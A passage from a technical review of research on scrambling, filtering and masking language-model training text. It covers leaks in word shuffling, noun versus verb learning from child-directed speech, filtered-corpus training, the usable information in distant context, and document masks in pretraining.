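Another leak is accidental. A random order sometimes leaves two neighbours side by side, and this happens more often in short sentences. In a free shuffle of $n$ words, a given pair has $n-1$ ways to end up adjacent and in the right order, out of $n(n-1)$ ways to place its two words, so

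$$P(\text{pair survives}) = \frac{n-1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The chance that a random shuffle keeps two neighboring words together and in the same order is 5% in a sentence of 20 words and 20% in a sentence of five. Sinha and colleagues' procedure requires every word to move, which can raise this chance. A sentence of three different words "a b c" has only two permitted orders, "b c a" and "c a b", and each preserves one of the two original pairs. Over a large corpus, common pairs from short sentences therefore still occur together in the right order more often than expected by chance.

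The last leak remains even if the tokenizer and the accidental pairs contribute nothing. Short sentences use different words from long ones. "Thank" is common in short formulas such as "thank you", while formal writing has longer sentences and its own vocabulary. Only sentences with at least 40 tokens have a position 40, so when the hidden token is there, the model can give a higher probability to words that are common in long sentences. Position therefore helps to predict the token even though the order within the sentence is completely random.

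Ravishankar and colleagues isolated this effect with two artificial corpora. For the first, they drew every token from a single frequency distribution and kept the original sentence lengths. A model trained on this corpus developed position embeddings with no structure. For the second, they split the vocabulary into two halves that were about equally frequent overall, and split the sentences into short and long ones so that each group contained about half of the tokens. Tokens in short sentences came from one half of the vocabulary 80% of the time, and tokens in long sentences came from the other half equally often. The position embeddings of a model trained on this corpus developed structure.

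The four combinations of sentence type and vocabulary half have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the same as the words and numbers in the previous section's invented corpus, so each token carries 0.278 bits of information about the type of its sentence. This link is probably much stronger than in real text. The control shows that sentence length can give meaning to positions, but not how much it did so in the original experiment.

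Sinha and colleagues worried about a different leak. They used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could all receive the same permutation, which a model might learn to undo. They trained another model with varying seeds. It scored within half a point of the earlier results on six tasks and 2.3 points higher on PAWS, so the results are unlikely to come from a model learning to unscramble sentences. The other leaks have not been checked this way in full-size models. Ravishankar and colleagues did not intend their small models for fine-tuning, so we can't say how many of the word-shuffled model's 18.0 points came from order that the shuffle failed to remove.

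### Tasks that need more context

In their reply, Ravishankar and colleagues also questioned the choice of benchmarks. They fine-tuned the same models on most of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. A typical puzzle of this kind is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well. To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who did the explaining, which English conveys through word order.

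On two of the eight tasks, the word-shuffled model was only 1.75 points behind on average, similar to the earlier gap of 3.3 points. On the other six, the average gap was 8.1 points. These six included yes/no questions about a passage, reading comprehension and the pronoun puzzles, which all depend more on context.

The contrast makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because Ravishankar and colleagues seem to have grouped the tasks after seeing the gaps. The average gap over all eight tasks is 6.5 points, still about twice the earlier figure. However, one of the two "easy" tasks, a reading test called MultiRC, looks easy only on the score they averaged. If a model has to get every part of a question right, the score falls from 21.9% to 15.0% for the word-shuffled model.

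A difference in points also understates the loss on tests where guessing scores well. On WinoGrande, guessing gives 50%, the normal model 62.9% and the word-shuffled model 55.7%, so shuffling removes more than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing. On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, the score falls from 73.5 to 61.1. Keeping runs of four words intact raises it only to 64.6, whereas on PAWS it recovered nearly all of the loss. ReCoRD and WinoGrande are both filtered datasets: their creators removed examples that a model could solve from superficial cues, which often consist of words that tend to go together.

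### Unnecessary for a benchmark, or irrelevant to the representations

The experiments support the claim that a model can do well on QQP and QNLI, and to a lesser extent on most of GLUE, without having seen natural word order in pretraining. These results do not imply that word order has little influence on the representations a model develops, and the tests of verb agreement and swapped neighbours contradict that idea.

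Even apart from the quality of its questions, GLUE is a poor measure of what a data ablation has removed, because fine-tuning on labelled sentences in normal order reintroduces the word order that researchers removed from the training text. A high score may mean that the task didn't require word order, or that the model learned it during fine-tuning. Shuffling the fine-tuning examples can separate these possibilities for each task, and for PAWS the score was largely due to learning during fine-tuning. Probing a frozen model avoids this problem, provided the probe isn't powerful enough to learn the missing property itself.

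Normally trained models also depend heavily on word order for the task they were trained on. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two multilingual relatives of BERT lost 91 to 98% of their accuracy at filling in missing words, across five languages, when the sentences were fully scrambled. A benchmark score that stays high when words are shuffled is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores order.

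For some purposes the words alone are enough, even in much newer systems. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), language models had to answer problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition using a chain of reasoning whose words were in random order. They retained between 62 and 90% of their accuracy. When the original words were replaced with words drawn by overall frequency, the models scored at most 2.67%. The word-shuffled and frequency-only versions of RoBERTa differ in the same way. However, a chain of reasoning usually contains its answer, and shuffling doesn't remove it, so the task is more like finding the answer than following an argument.

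How much word order matters depends on which feature the model is learning and how far back the words are. Zhu and colleagues used shuffled child-directed speech to study how models learn verb meanings, and O'Connor and Andreas shuffled only the more distant part of a model's context.

### Pretraining on scrambled text since 2024

Later experiments have mostly measured how well a model can learn to predict scrambled text, and they have removed some of the word-order information that earlier shuffling left in. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early next-token model from OpenAI, on about 100 million words of English altered in various ways. They shuffled after tokenizing, so the pieces of a word no longer stayed together. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was lowest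 for normal English and highest when every sentence had its own random order. It was somewhat lower than that maximum when all sentences of the same length had the same permutation, so GPT-2 can learn something from a repeated permutation.

High perplexity on randomly shuffled text is partly unavoidable. For a sentence of $n$ different words, the unpredictability of a random order comes on top of the unpredictability of the words themselves:

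$$H_{\text{shuffled}} = H(\text{words}) + \log_2 n!, \qquad H_{\text{natural}} = H(\text{words}) + H(\text{order} \mid \text{words})$$

With ten words, $\log_2 10!$ is 21.8 bits, or about 2.2 bits per word, and no model can do better. In normal English the words largely determine their order, so the second term is much smaller. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection, that shuffled languages are hard to learn because they are more complex or more random. A rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence about whether the representations have changed.

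Using one fixed permutation for each sentence length avoids most of this problem, because the text remains almost as predictable in principle. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-2 in 12 languages. The natural version was the easiest for the model in every language except Italian, where reversing every pair of tokens made no significant difference. This pattern did not hold between languages, as normal Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested nine languages with other perturbations and was more sceptical, concluding that GPT-2 fails to separate natural languages from impossible ones.

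*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic shuffling study. It varies the word order of European Parliament speeches in ten languages continuously, from normal to completely irregular to fully reversed, and trains small models from scratch on the resulting text. Irregular order made the text harder to predict in every language, while reversal had almost no effect. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, so prediction seems to depend more on words being near the words they go with than on the direction in which they appear.

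They also compared shuffling whole words with shuffling subword tokens. Shuffling subwords made prediction harder still, particularly in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to have more pieces. This agrees with the explanation of the tokenizer leak, since the pieces of a word evidently help with prediction when they stay together. But Mayer Martins and colleagues prefer to shuffle whole words, because they want to disturb word order without destroying the internal structure of words. They therefore want to preserve what Ravishankar and colleagues regarded as a leak.

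Using larger models doesn't remove the effect of random shuffling. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) further trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on altered English. When the words of each sentence were put in a random order, perplexity was 34% higher than for normal text in the smallest Qwen model and 39% higher in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. When all sentences of the same length were reordered in the same way, the gap narrowed with model size, from 22% to 17%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of meaning under random shuffling, though the extra unpredictability would be enough to explain it. These models had already read trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment shows how well they adapt to scrambled language but gives little evidence about where their representations came from.

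There is less new work on the representations themselves, and the results don't all agree. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) repeats the test for swapped neighbours on models pretrained without position information, which do no better than 50% for most languages. Some models with position information did equally poorly, apparently because their training had not converged. Kallini and colleagues, however, probed their GPT-2 models for how words group into phrases and found minimal differences between those trained on normal and altered text.

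*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the original 2021 models, the word-shuffled RoBERTa, with a probe that can do much less of the parsing itself. The probe maps each word's vector linearly to a point in a 64-dimensional space and then connects the points by the shortest possible tree. With BERT's vectors, this tree contains 81.5% of the links in the correct dependency tree. The figure is 76 to 79% for four other normally trained models and 9.3% for the word-shuffled RoBERTa, where it hardly varies between layers. A tree drawn at random would contain any given link with probability $2/n$, which is 9% for a sentence of 22 words, so the probe found essentially no grammar in the shuffled model's vectors.

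That result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 probes, which keeps it from settling the matter in favour of word order. If a word's position is linearly readable from the shuffled model, as Ravishankar and colleagues found, a probe could use the positions to connect each word to the next. It would then get every dependency between adjacent words right, and English has many of those. Differences in how the two groups extracted or probed the vectors may explain the conflict. The comparison also lacks a RoBERTa trained in the same way on text in natural order. Sinha and colleagues released that model with the shuffled ones, so running the same probe on it would take little effort.

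## Verbs and nouns: order against neighbouring words

Benchmarks such as GLUE give one score for a whole task, so they can't show whether some kinds of words depend on order more than others. Verbs are the obvious candidates. In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children infer a verb's meaning partly from the grammar of the sentences they hear it in, an idea called syntactic bootstrapping. Children often learn little about a verb from watching what happens while an adult speaks. A parent may say "Let's see if Granny's home!" while reaching for the phone. Children also can't see thinking or knowing, and the same event can be described as chasing or fleeing.

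The grammar of a sentence gives some clues to a verb's meaning. "Abigail [verb] Betty" suggests that Abigail did something to Betty, which "Abigail and Betty [verb]" does not. A verb followed by a clause such as "if Granny's home" probably describes something in the mind. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether language models also rely on such clues, and based their test on an older experiment with people.

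### Guessing words from partial clues

Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, showed 84 students silent videos of mothers playing with toddlers. A beep marked each moment when the mother had said a particular word, and after six beeps the students had to name it. They identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. For eight of the 24 verbs, including "think", "know" and "like", nobody named the right word.

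In a later experiment, 120 other students guessed 24 common verbs, with a different set of clues for each group of 20.

| Clues | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent video | 7.7% |
| Nouns from the mother's sentences, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Video and list of nouns | 29% |
| Sentences with nonsense words in place of all nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| Sentences with a nonsense word in place of the verb only | 75% |
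| The same sentences with video | 90.4% |

The alphabetical list gives the co-occurring words without their order. The nonsense sentences keep the order, the word endings and function words such as "the" and "if", but hardly any content words. From these sentences, the students identified mental verbs such as "want" and "think" 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the other verbs.

The students already knew all these words, so the experiment measures how much each clue reveals about a word, not whether a learner uses it. The difference between nouns and verbs may also be due to how easily people can picture the words. Other students rated almost every noun as easier to picture than almost every verb. Once Gillette and colleagues accounted for these ratings, part of speech made no further difference to success with the videos.

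### Two ways to alter speech to children

A researcher can train a model on sentences without word order, an experiment that would be impossible with a child. Zhu and colleagues used about 3 million sentences, or 10 million tokens, from transcripts of adults talking to children. They trained two small models from scratch: a masked-word model of the RoBERTa type, with 8 layers and 256 numbers per token, and a next-token model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. They trained each model for five passes through each version of the text and repeated every run from five random starts.

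| Version of the text | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
| Word order removed | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |
| Co-occurrence with the verb removed | you can eat your one when it's built |
| Co-occurrence with a noun removed | you can say your supper when it's trapped |

The shuffling procedure is the one Sinha and colleagues used, and it has the leaks described in the previous section. The third version replaces words with others of the same part of speech, as described in the section on perturbations, but keeps the main verb. The fourth keeps one noun per sentence instead and is used in a separate experiment on nouns.

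All the test sentences came from unaltered speech that the models had not trained on. For RoBERTa, the researchers hid the main verb in 109,984 sentences and counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the original verb above the other 30,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. For example, the answer to "Can you ___ me more?" is "tell", and "show" counts as an error.

GPT-2 can't use the words after a gap, so its test used minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one word. One sentence had the original verb and the other had a verb of similar frequency. For example, "If you don't want a new mother you better be good" was compared with versions containing "play", "push", "give", "stick" and "listen". The model was right if it gave the original sentence the higher probability, and guessing would be right half the time. Some substitutes also make good sentences, so 100% accuracy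 isn't realistic. The sentences had to be more than ten words long, because almost any verb fits a short one such as "push it".

### Opposite rankings

For verbs, both models did best after training on the original text, worse after replacement and worst after shuffling. For nouns, they again did best with the original text, but did worse after replacement than after shuffling. Both architectures showed this reversal, although their training objectives and tests differed.

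Mental verbs depended on order more than physical verbs did, as they had for the students. In GPT-2, shuffling lowered the score by 9 percentage points on mental verbs and 5 on physical verbs. RoBERTa differed in the same direction. The list of physical verbs, taken from the human experiment, includes "say", which often introduces a clause as "think" does. If anything, this probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

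It is less clear whether physical verbs depend more on their neighbours than mental verbs do. Replacement hurt physical verbs more in RoBERTa, but GPT-2 showed no significant difference, and Zhu and colleagues have no firm explanation.

They expected the shuffle that keeps noun phrases whole to do less harm to verbs, but it made no real difference. It did help with nouns, presumably because an adjective beside a noun is a good clue to which noun it is. Adults rarely use long noun phrases with small children, so the two kinds of shuffling may have been too similar to test the idea about verbs.

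### Does one ablation simply remove more?

Replacement might do less damage to verbs only because it removes less information. Shuffling moves every word, while replacement leaves the main verb, pronouns and function words unchanged. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, rebuilt the procedure and found that it changed only 10.3% of the words in speech to children. Sentences in that speech average 4.55 words, so the procedure replaced slightly less than one word for every two sentences, and more than half of the sentences must have kept all their words.

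Zhu and colleagues foresaw this objection and ran the noun experiment to answer it. Suppose that only the amount of lost information mattered. Each ablation $a$ would then have a severity $s_a$, and the loss of accuracy $L$ for either kind of word would be an increasing function of it:

$$L_{\text{verb}}(a) = f_{\text{verb}}(s_a), \qquad L_{\text{noun}}(a) = f_{\text{noun}}(s_a)$$

The two functions may differ, since nouns may be easier or harder to learn overall. But if only the amount of information mattered, the more severe ablation would do more damage to both nouns and verbs. A reversed ranking contradicts this, so the type of information must matter too. The noun experiment is a good control because this argument doesn't require measuring order and co-occurrence in a common unit.

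This comparison assumes that both ablations are the same in the noun and verb experiments, but only the shuffling is. If replacement were more severe than shuffling for nouns and less severe for verbs, severity alone would produce both rankings.

In a sentence with $V$ verbs, $N$ nouns and $A$ adjectives and adverbs, including at least one verb and one noun, the verb version keeps one verb and the noun version keeps one noun. Both replace $V + N + A - 1$ words, so the count gives little reason to think the noun version is harsher. But the noun version changes the main verb, and a random verb often doesn't fit the grammar around it, as in "you can say your supper". It therefore damages some of the grammar along with the co-occurrence, while the verb version leaves the main verb in grammar that suits it. The noun version may well be harsher, though it would have to be harsher than a complete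 shuffle to explain the result.

Researchers could settle this with a single altered corpus that keeps one random content word per sentence, sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and replaces the rest. They could then test the same model on both nouns and verbs. Until then, the reversal is strong evidence that nouns and verbs depend on different information, but it doesn't quite exclude the simpler explanation.

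Evidence that doesn't involve nouns also supports the finding for verbs. Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on four kinds of text of equal size. Replacement changed 11.3% of the words in adult conversation, 24.2% in a collection of mostly books and periodicals, and 26.3% in Wikipedia. The damage to verbs grew with the share of words replaced, so the amount of replacement matters. But shuffling did more damage than replacement in all four kinds of text, even where replacement had changed about a quarter of the words.

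Shuffling lowered the model's accuracy on speech to children by 13 points, from 92.9%. The loss was about the same for adult conversation, 3.2 points larger for the books and periodicals, and 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia. These results suggest that conversation in general is suited to learning verbs without grammar, whereas an earlier study had suggested that this was special to speech to children.

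### Choosing a verb and representing its meaning

Both tests measure how well a model predicts a word, and Zhu and colleagues use this as a proxy for what it has learned about the word's meaning. This is riskier for verbs than for nouns. "If you don't listen a new mother" is wrong because "listen" can't take a direct object, so a model could reject it without knowing what "listen" means. The noun test used sentences such as "I'll buy you one down the beach for ten cents", with "wave", "motor", "bite" and "turkey" as alternatives to "beach". All four fit the grammar, so the model has to judge which noun suits the topic. The reversed ranking might therefore come partly from the tests, if the verb items test knowledge of grammar and the noun items test knowledge of which words go together.

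As in the earlier test of verb agreement, the models trained on shuffled text were at a disadvantage because normal sentences were new to them. Padovani and colleagues found that their models were accurate only when the test sentences came from the same kind of text as the training data. The noun experiment helps address this problem, because the shuffled models had the same disadvantage there and still beat the models trained on replaced words.

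Neither test measures the vectors. A model could lose its ability to put "think" in the right place and still give "think" and "know" similar vectors. Some evidence suggests that verb vectors can develop structure with little help from grammar. The earlier study of speech to children, from 2021, used word2vec, which has no explicit representation of sentence structure. As Padovani and colleagues recount, its vectors distinguished verbs of causing something from other verbs, though the test covered only 32 verbs. Word2vec worked best with small context windows, which preserve information about which words are close together. To find out what happens in a transformer, one would have to compare the verb vectors of the original, shuffled and replaced models.

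### Removing a construction and keeping its relatives

Shuffling disrupts every construction at once, whereas filtered-corpus training targets only one. Researchers delete the sentences that contain that construction, train a new model, and test it on the construction. If the model can still tell correct examples from incorrect ones, it must have learned from other sentences, which linguists call indirect evidence.

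Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied 15 such filters to a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a phrase like "of lights", 18.5% of the corpus. An example is "a sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb has to agree with "sketch" and not with the nearer "lights". The model could still learn agreement from simple subjects, and learn how such phrases work from objects. Other filters removed as little as 0.01% of the sentences. Filtering generally did little harm to grammatical judgements, both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. Some filters were narrow, though. The one for passives removed only those with verbs from the test, so plenty of other passives remained in the training data.

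In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) identified some of the indirect evidence from which models learn one odd construction. English allows "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally needs a singular noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words. To pass their test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four corrupted versions, so guessing would succeed $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%. Models trained without any of the detected examples still scored 47%, keeping almost two thirds of the margin over guessing.

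They also replaced the examples with an impossible order, as in "five beautiful a days". The resulting models scored 37% on the impossible order, which was in their training data, and about 43% on the correct one, which was not. The correct order evidently drew support from elsewhere in English, partly from phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go", which also treat a plural quantity as a single thing. When the researchers removed these phrases along with the original examples, the models assigned the construction a much lower probability, and randomly deleting far more text didn't have the same effect. Removing the related phrases had much less effect when the original examples stayed in the corpus.

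Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, come closest to testing a verb's grammar against its neighbouring words. They asked how a model learns that "the meeting lasted one hour" has no passive. One possible clue is that "last" rarely appears in the passive. In their corpus, it occurred 723 times in active sentences with an object and 4 times in sentences parsed as passive, while "drop" had 3,279 active and 1,146 passive uses. They cut the passives of "drop" to 18, which gave it the same ratio as "last", and retrained the model. The model's acceptability score for the passive of "drop" fell, and the same happened in all twelve pairs of verbs they tried.

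The other clue is meaning, because verbs that allow the passive usually describe an action that changes something. To test this, the researchers gave a verb that resists the passive the subjects and objects of a verb that allows it. The change also affected the model's judgements, independently of frequency. Changing a verb's neighbours can therefore change what a model learns about the verb's grammar, even when word order stays the same. Neither clue accounted for the whole difference between the two kinds of verb.

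Later studies have confirmed that indirect evidence matters, though how much depends on the construction. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025), models that had never seen the pattern in "gave her the book" or the one in "gave the book to her" still developed preferences between them based on phrase length. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that removing direct examples has limited effects that vary between constructions and models. It also reports that filtering out many ordinary questions changes how prominent the remaining ones are, such as those with "wanna", so the model trains on a different mixture of sentences as well as fewer examples of the target.

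In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for the sentences that might help, whereas most of these experiments start with a guess. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences by how much they supported correct judgements. They set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For every construction and from all five random starts, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 points.

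The influential sentences resembled the target construction more in structure than in vocabulary. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a much more complicated sentence in which "patients" requires "themselves" rather than "itself". By a measure of shared words, the influential sentences were only 15 to 33% closer to the test items than random sentences were. But they met the filters' structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did, across the 11 constructions where this could vary. This fits the finding that verbs depend on sentence structure, and extends it to other parts of grammar.

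The size of the losses is harder to interpret. They tended to be largest for constructions that the models had barely learned, including one on which the original models scored only 31%, worse than guessing. In such cases, the deletion may have changed how the models handle the test's sentence templates without removing any knowledge of the construction. Dai and colleagues also selected the sentences for their effect on this kind of test, so the retraining confirms that those sentences matter as a group but can't show which of their shared properties is responsible. Testing that would require removing one property at a time.

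## Long context: how much of its detail a model uses

Language models also use text from hundreds of tokens back. This distant text might help because of its details, such as who did what to whom, or only because it reveals the topic and the likely vocabulary. In a 2018 study, researchers tried to find out which by shuffling and deleting distant words in the input to a trained model. O'Connor and Andreas altered distant text too, but they also trained their models on the altered text.

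### Usable information

A text can contain information that no practical model can extract. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a hashed password, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. The hash almost identifies the password in principle, because very few passwords produce it, but a language model that has read the hash predicts the password no better than it would without it.

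Usable information, a measure that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, counts only what a given class of models can exploit. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be that class, for example all transformers of a certain design. To find out how much a context $X$ helps to predict a word $Y$, one takes the best model in the class that doesn't receive $X$ and the best one that does, and subtracts their losses:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log p_1(Y)] - \inf_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log p_2(Y \mid X)]$$

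An ablation removes some share of this information. O'Connor and Andreas calculate the share from the losses of three models, each trained under its own condition:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 4.00 with the full distant context, 4.20 without it and 4.11 with it shuffled. The full distant context then lowers the loss by 0.20, and shuffling removes 0.11 of that reduction, or 55%.

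For each alteration, they trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. Every sequence began with 512 altered tokens, followed by up to 512 tokens of normal text, and only the normal text counted towards the loss. They scored the first 256 normal tokens as the mid-range condition and the next 256 as the long-range condition, so at least 256 normal tokens separate every long-range token from the altered text.

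### Shuffling the distant text

| Change to the distant text | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Runs of three words kept whole, their order shuffled throughout | 31% | 50% |
| Runs of three words shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled inside each run of three | 14% | 41% |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Replaced by earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

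Shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55% in the long range, compared with 84% for shuffling across all 512 tokens. Sentence order hardly matters at that distance, so most of the difference probably comes from keeping each sentence's words together. Keeping neighbouring words together helps further. In the mid-range, shuffling words only within runs of three removed just 15% or so, even though this can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man".

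Word order matters more when the text is further away, but the percentages are shares of different totals. A model with only a few normal tokens of context gains a lot from any hint about the topic, and shuffled text still gives such hints. After 256 normal tokens, the model can already identify the topic, so what distant text can still add probably depends more on detail. This would also explain why earlier text from the same document, which mostly supplies topic and style, is such a poor replacement.

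The long-range percentages are also shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, or about 0.04 in loss per token. Removing 55% of that improvement raises perplexity by a little over 2%.

### Deleting kinds of words

In other runs, O'Connor and Andreas deleted words instead of moving them. Keeping only the nouns lost 20% of the usable information in the mid-range, and keeping the nouns and verbs lost 13%. Keeping only names and quantities lost 39% in the mid-range and 31% in the long range, so distant text provides more than names that may come up again. Function words alone preserved much less usable information than nouns alone.

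In the long range, models that received only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted better than models that received every word, so the measured share of information removed was negative. This couldn't happen with the best possible model, which the definition assumes, because deleting words can't add information. But a real model trained on limited text can overfit, learning accidental patterns that don't recur in new text. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletions left fewer such patterns to learn. They tried to exploit the effect by filling the freed space with nouns and verbs from even further back, which helped by 0.2% in the mid-range but hurt by 0.6% in the long range.

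The paper's abstract reports that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns remove less than 15% of the usable information. The detailed results include the 55% and 20% reported above, so the paper supports a weaker claim. Models can do without much of the grammar of distant text, but at long range they lose a good part of that text's value when local word order is lost.

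None of this measures representations directly. Every sequence also included 512 tokens of normal text, from which the models could learn what words mean and how sentences work. A small loss therefore shows that distant grammar adds little to prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could form its representations without grammar.

### Retrained models and finished models

The 2018 study tested a finished model on altered text, which mixes two costs. Some of the increase in loss comes from missing information, and some from the model's unfamiliarity with scrambled or incomplete input. A retrained model makes it possible to separate them:

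$$L_{\text{finished}} - L_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{retrained}} - L_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{finished}} - L_{\text{retrained}})}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}$$

All the losses except $L_{\text{full}}$ are measured on altered text. In the earlier example, the retrained model had a loss of 4.11. If a finished model has a loss of 4.18 on the same shuffled text, 0.11 of the increase comes from missing information and 0.07 from unfamiliarity.

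O'Connor and Andreas ran both kinds of test. They trained the finished model on normal text with randomly shortened contexts, so that its training at least included the padding tokens that fill the gaps left by deletions. The two tests gave roughly similar results for shuffling that kept runs of three words together, and differed most for deletions. Giving the finished model only a list of nouns as context raised its loss considerably, although a model trained on such lists could extract most of the same information from them.

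*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives a more drastic example from current models. Its experiments place a fact in a long context with irrelevant filler text. At 32,000 tokens, a model retrieved the fact 96 to 99% of the time when neutral filler was visible, but only 48 to 54% when a mask hid the filler. The mask removed no useful information, but the remaining tokens kept their original positions, leaving long gaps of a kind that never occur in training.

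### Packing and document masks

Developers also do something like a context ablation in ordinary pretraining, usually for speed or quality. Most documents are shorter than the training sequence, so developers pack several into one. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, gives an example with sequences of about 4,000 tokens. A 400-token granola bar recipe, a 300-token piece of code and a 1,000-token article on climate change share a sequence with the start of a 3,000-token Python file. More than 80% of the documents in several common training collections have fewer than 2,000 tokens, so such mixtures are normal.

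In a standard next-token model, every token can attend to all earlier tokens in the sequence, so the Python code can draw on the recipe. A document mask prevents this. The network calculates a score for each pair of positions $i$ and $j$, adds a mask value $M_{ij}$, and converts the results into attention weights:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and both tokens are in the same document} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

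A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. This removes only the connections between documents and leaves their text and order unchanged. The limits on numbers that Fu and colleagues use to study number embeddings work the same way.

Randomly chosen documents contain almost no information about one another, so by the definition of usable information, masking attention between them should not hurt the model. It might even help, if some training is otherwise wasted on learning to ignore unrelated documents.

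Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, found a large benefit from the mask. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens with and without it. The mask lowered perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41 with sequences of 2,048 tokens and from 9.07 to 8.08 with sequences of 8,192. The improvement was largest for computer code. Scores on factual questions answered from memory also rose, from 8.0% to 11.0% with the longer sequences. Training with the mask took about 4% longer.

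Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit to less distraction. When they placed an unrelated document of 256 tokens before another one, models trained without the mask still gave it about half of their attention after 256 tokens of the new document. That figure may overstate the distraction, because transformers often give a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, and here that token belonged to the unrelated document. The perplexity comparison may also favour the mask somewhat, because every test document was scored on its own. The masked models had seen all their training documents that way, while the other models had mostly seen documents that followed something else.

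Later comparisons found smaller effects. In *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean-English model, the document mask raised the average benchmark score from 43.4% to 44.5% in a test with 1.3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens of English. Hugging Face saw no difference in a model with about a billion parameters, apart from a slight gain on one benchmark. It still used the mask for *SmolLM3* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters, mainly because the mask makes training on long sequences faster and more stable. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports consistently better results with a document mask in a different kind of model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.

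### Less noise or shorter context?

A document mask also shortens the context. In the example with the recipe, the average token in a 4,096-token sequence has about 2,048 tokens before it. With the mask, the formula for segments of unequal length gives

$$\frac{400 \cdot 399 + 300 \cdot 299 + 1000 \cdot 999 + 2396 \cdot 2395}{2 \cdot 4096} \approx 853$$

(ignoring the tokens that separate documents). If masked models do better, the reason may be the missing noise or the shorter context.

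Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SkyLadder* that the length of the context window is an important factor. They trained models of up to a billion parameters with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens, each on the same number of tokens, and shorter windows gave better average benchmark scores. This held with and without document masks, and even for models without position information. With masks and a limit of 8,192 tokens, fewer than 1% of the contexts reached the limit.

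They then let the window grow during training, from 32 tokens to 8,192, and combined this with both kinds of mask:

| Average benchmark score | Fixed window | Growing window |
|---|---|---|
| Documents can see each other | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Document mask | 47.4 | 49.3 |

The mask helps when the window is fixed and makes the score slightly worse when the window grows. If noise from other documents were the main problem, the mask should have helped in both cases. In a separate experiment, a window that shrank during training did almost no better than a fixed one, so short contexts seem to be useful mainly at the start of training.

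Books provide a cleaner test because a long window can contain a single document, so unrelated documents can't explain a decline in scores. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from books of at least 65,536 tokens each, and varied only the window length. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then fell. Text prediction was best with a window of about 8,192 tokens.

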